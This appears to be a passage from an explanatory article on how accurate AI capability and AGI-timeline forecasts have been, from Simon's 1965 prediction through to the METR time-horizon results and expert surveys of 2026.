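The running forecast was good, and perhaps slightly cautious, since a robot won Beijing's half-marathon in 2026 in less than the human record time. The other forecasts had the order almost backwards. Robots still struggle with laundry, while language models have helped to settle famous problems in mathematics. The forecast dates for mathematics look decades too late, although the standard for research has perhaps not been met. It requires the machine to choose its own theorems and work without help, and a mathematician steered Claude towards the Riemann proof.

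The respondents expected machines to write school essays by 2026 and drive lorries by 2027, but not to write a bestselling book until 2049 or work as surgeons until 2053. This order roughly follows how much training people need for each task, rather than simply putting physical tasks before cognitive ones. Despite Moravec's warning, most AI researchers seem to have judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people.

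Expectations have probably changed since then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) highlights three milestones that researchers in 2023 gave at least a 50 percent chance of being reached by 2028: building a payment website, composing a convincing pop song, and downloading and adapting a language model. All three are done on a computer, but they are selected examples rather than a full ranking, so they only hint that researchers now expect AI to manage digital work first.

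### Simon's prediction and other errors

Herbert Simon, who helped write one of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. He made no exception for physical work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected machines soon to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. By 1985, Simon's deadline, no machine could do any of these things, except perhaps grease a car on an assembly line built for the task.

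Simon had also predicted in 1958, with Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, predicting that machines would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists ten years later.

Sceptics have made mistakes of similar size. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best people at Go, but it took 19. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved 50 percent. They also overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures designed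 to mislead them.

The optimists in these examples were mostly wrong about whole jobs or general ability, and the sceptics were mostly wrong about games and tests with a clear score. This fits the evidence from workplaces, where machines do best when somebody has already defined the task. But people remember spectacular failures, so famous examples may exaggerate both kinds of error. Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox came from a similar selection of examples.

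### How accurate the forecasters have been

To avoid relying on a few famous cases, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. Their 2012 analysis found that more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing, and that experts' dates were similar to other people's. A date that far ahead is close enough to interest people but usually too distant for forecasters to be held to it. The 2042 date from AI Impacts was 18 years ahead when researchers gave it, which is in the same range, though this doesn't prove it wrong.

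Recent short-term forecasts have mostly been too low. When the record 80 percent time horizon for any model was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what the record would be by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute had already concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

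METR's November results suggest that the forecast was also too low for the end of the year. If the best models' 50 percent horizon is now a 40-hour working week, their 80 percent horizon would be about 3.6 hours at Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 between the two, and about twice that at a ratio like GPT-5's. METR has changed its tasks since the spring, so the comparison is rough.

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so it is sensible to treat the range of possible AGI dates as wider than the surveys suggest, at both ends. Moving every expert's date earlier to correct for the caution of the 2010s would be a mistake, because benchmark scores can rise quickly while machines still lack other abilities that AGI requires. The same correction would have made Simon's prediction from the 1960s, which was already too early, even less accurate. Researchers' reasons, such as the shortage of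 data on touch, are more useful than their dates because other people can check them.

Success at predicting benchmarks also does not show whose date for human-level AI to trust. Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but chance could explain the difference.
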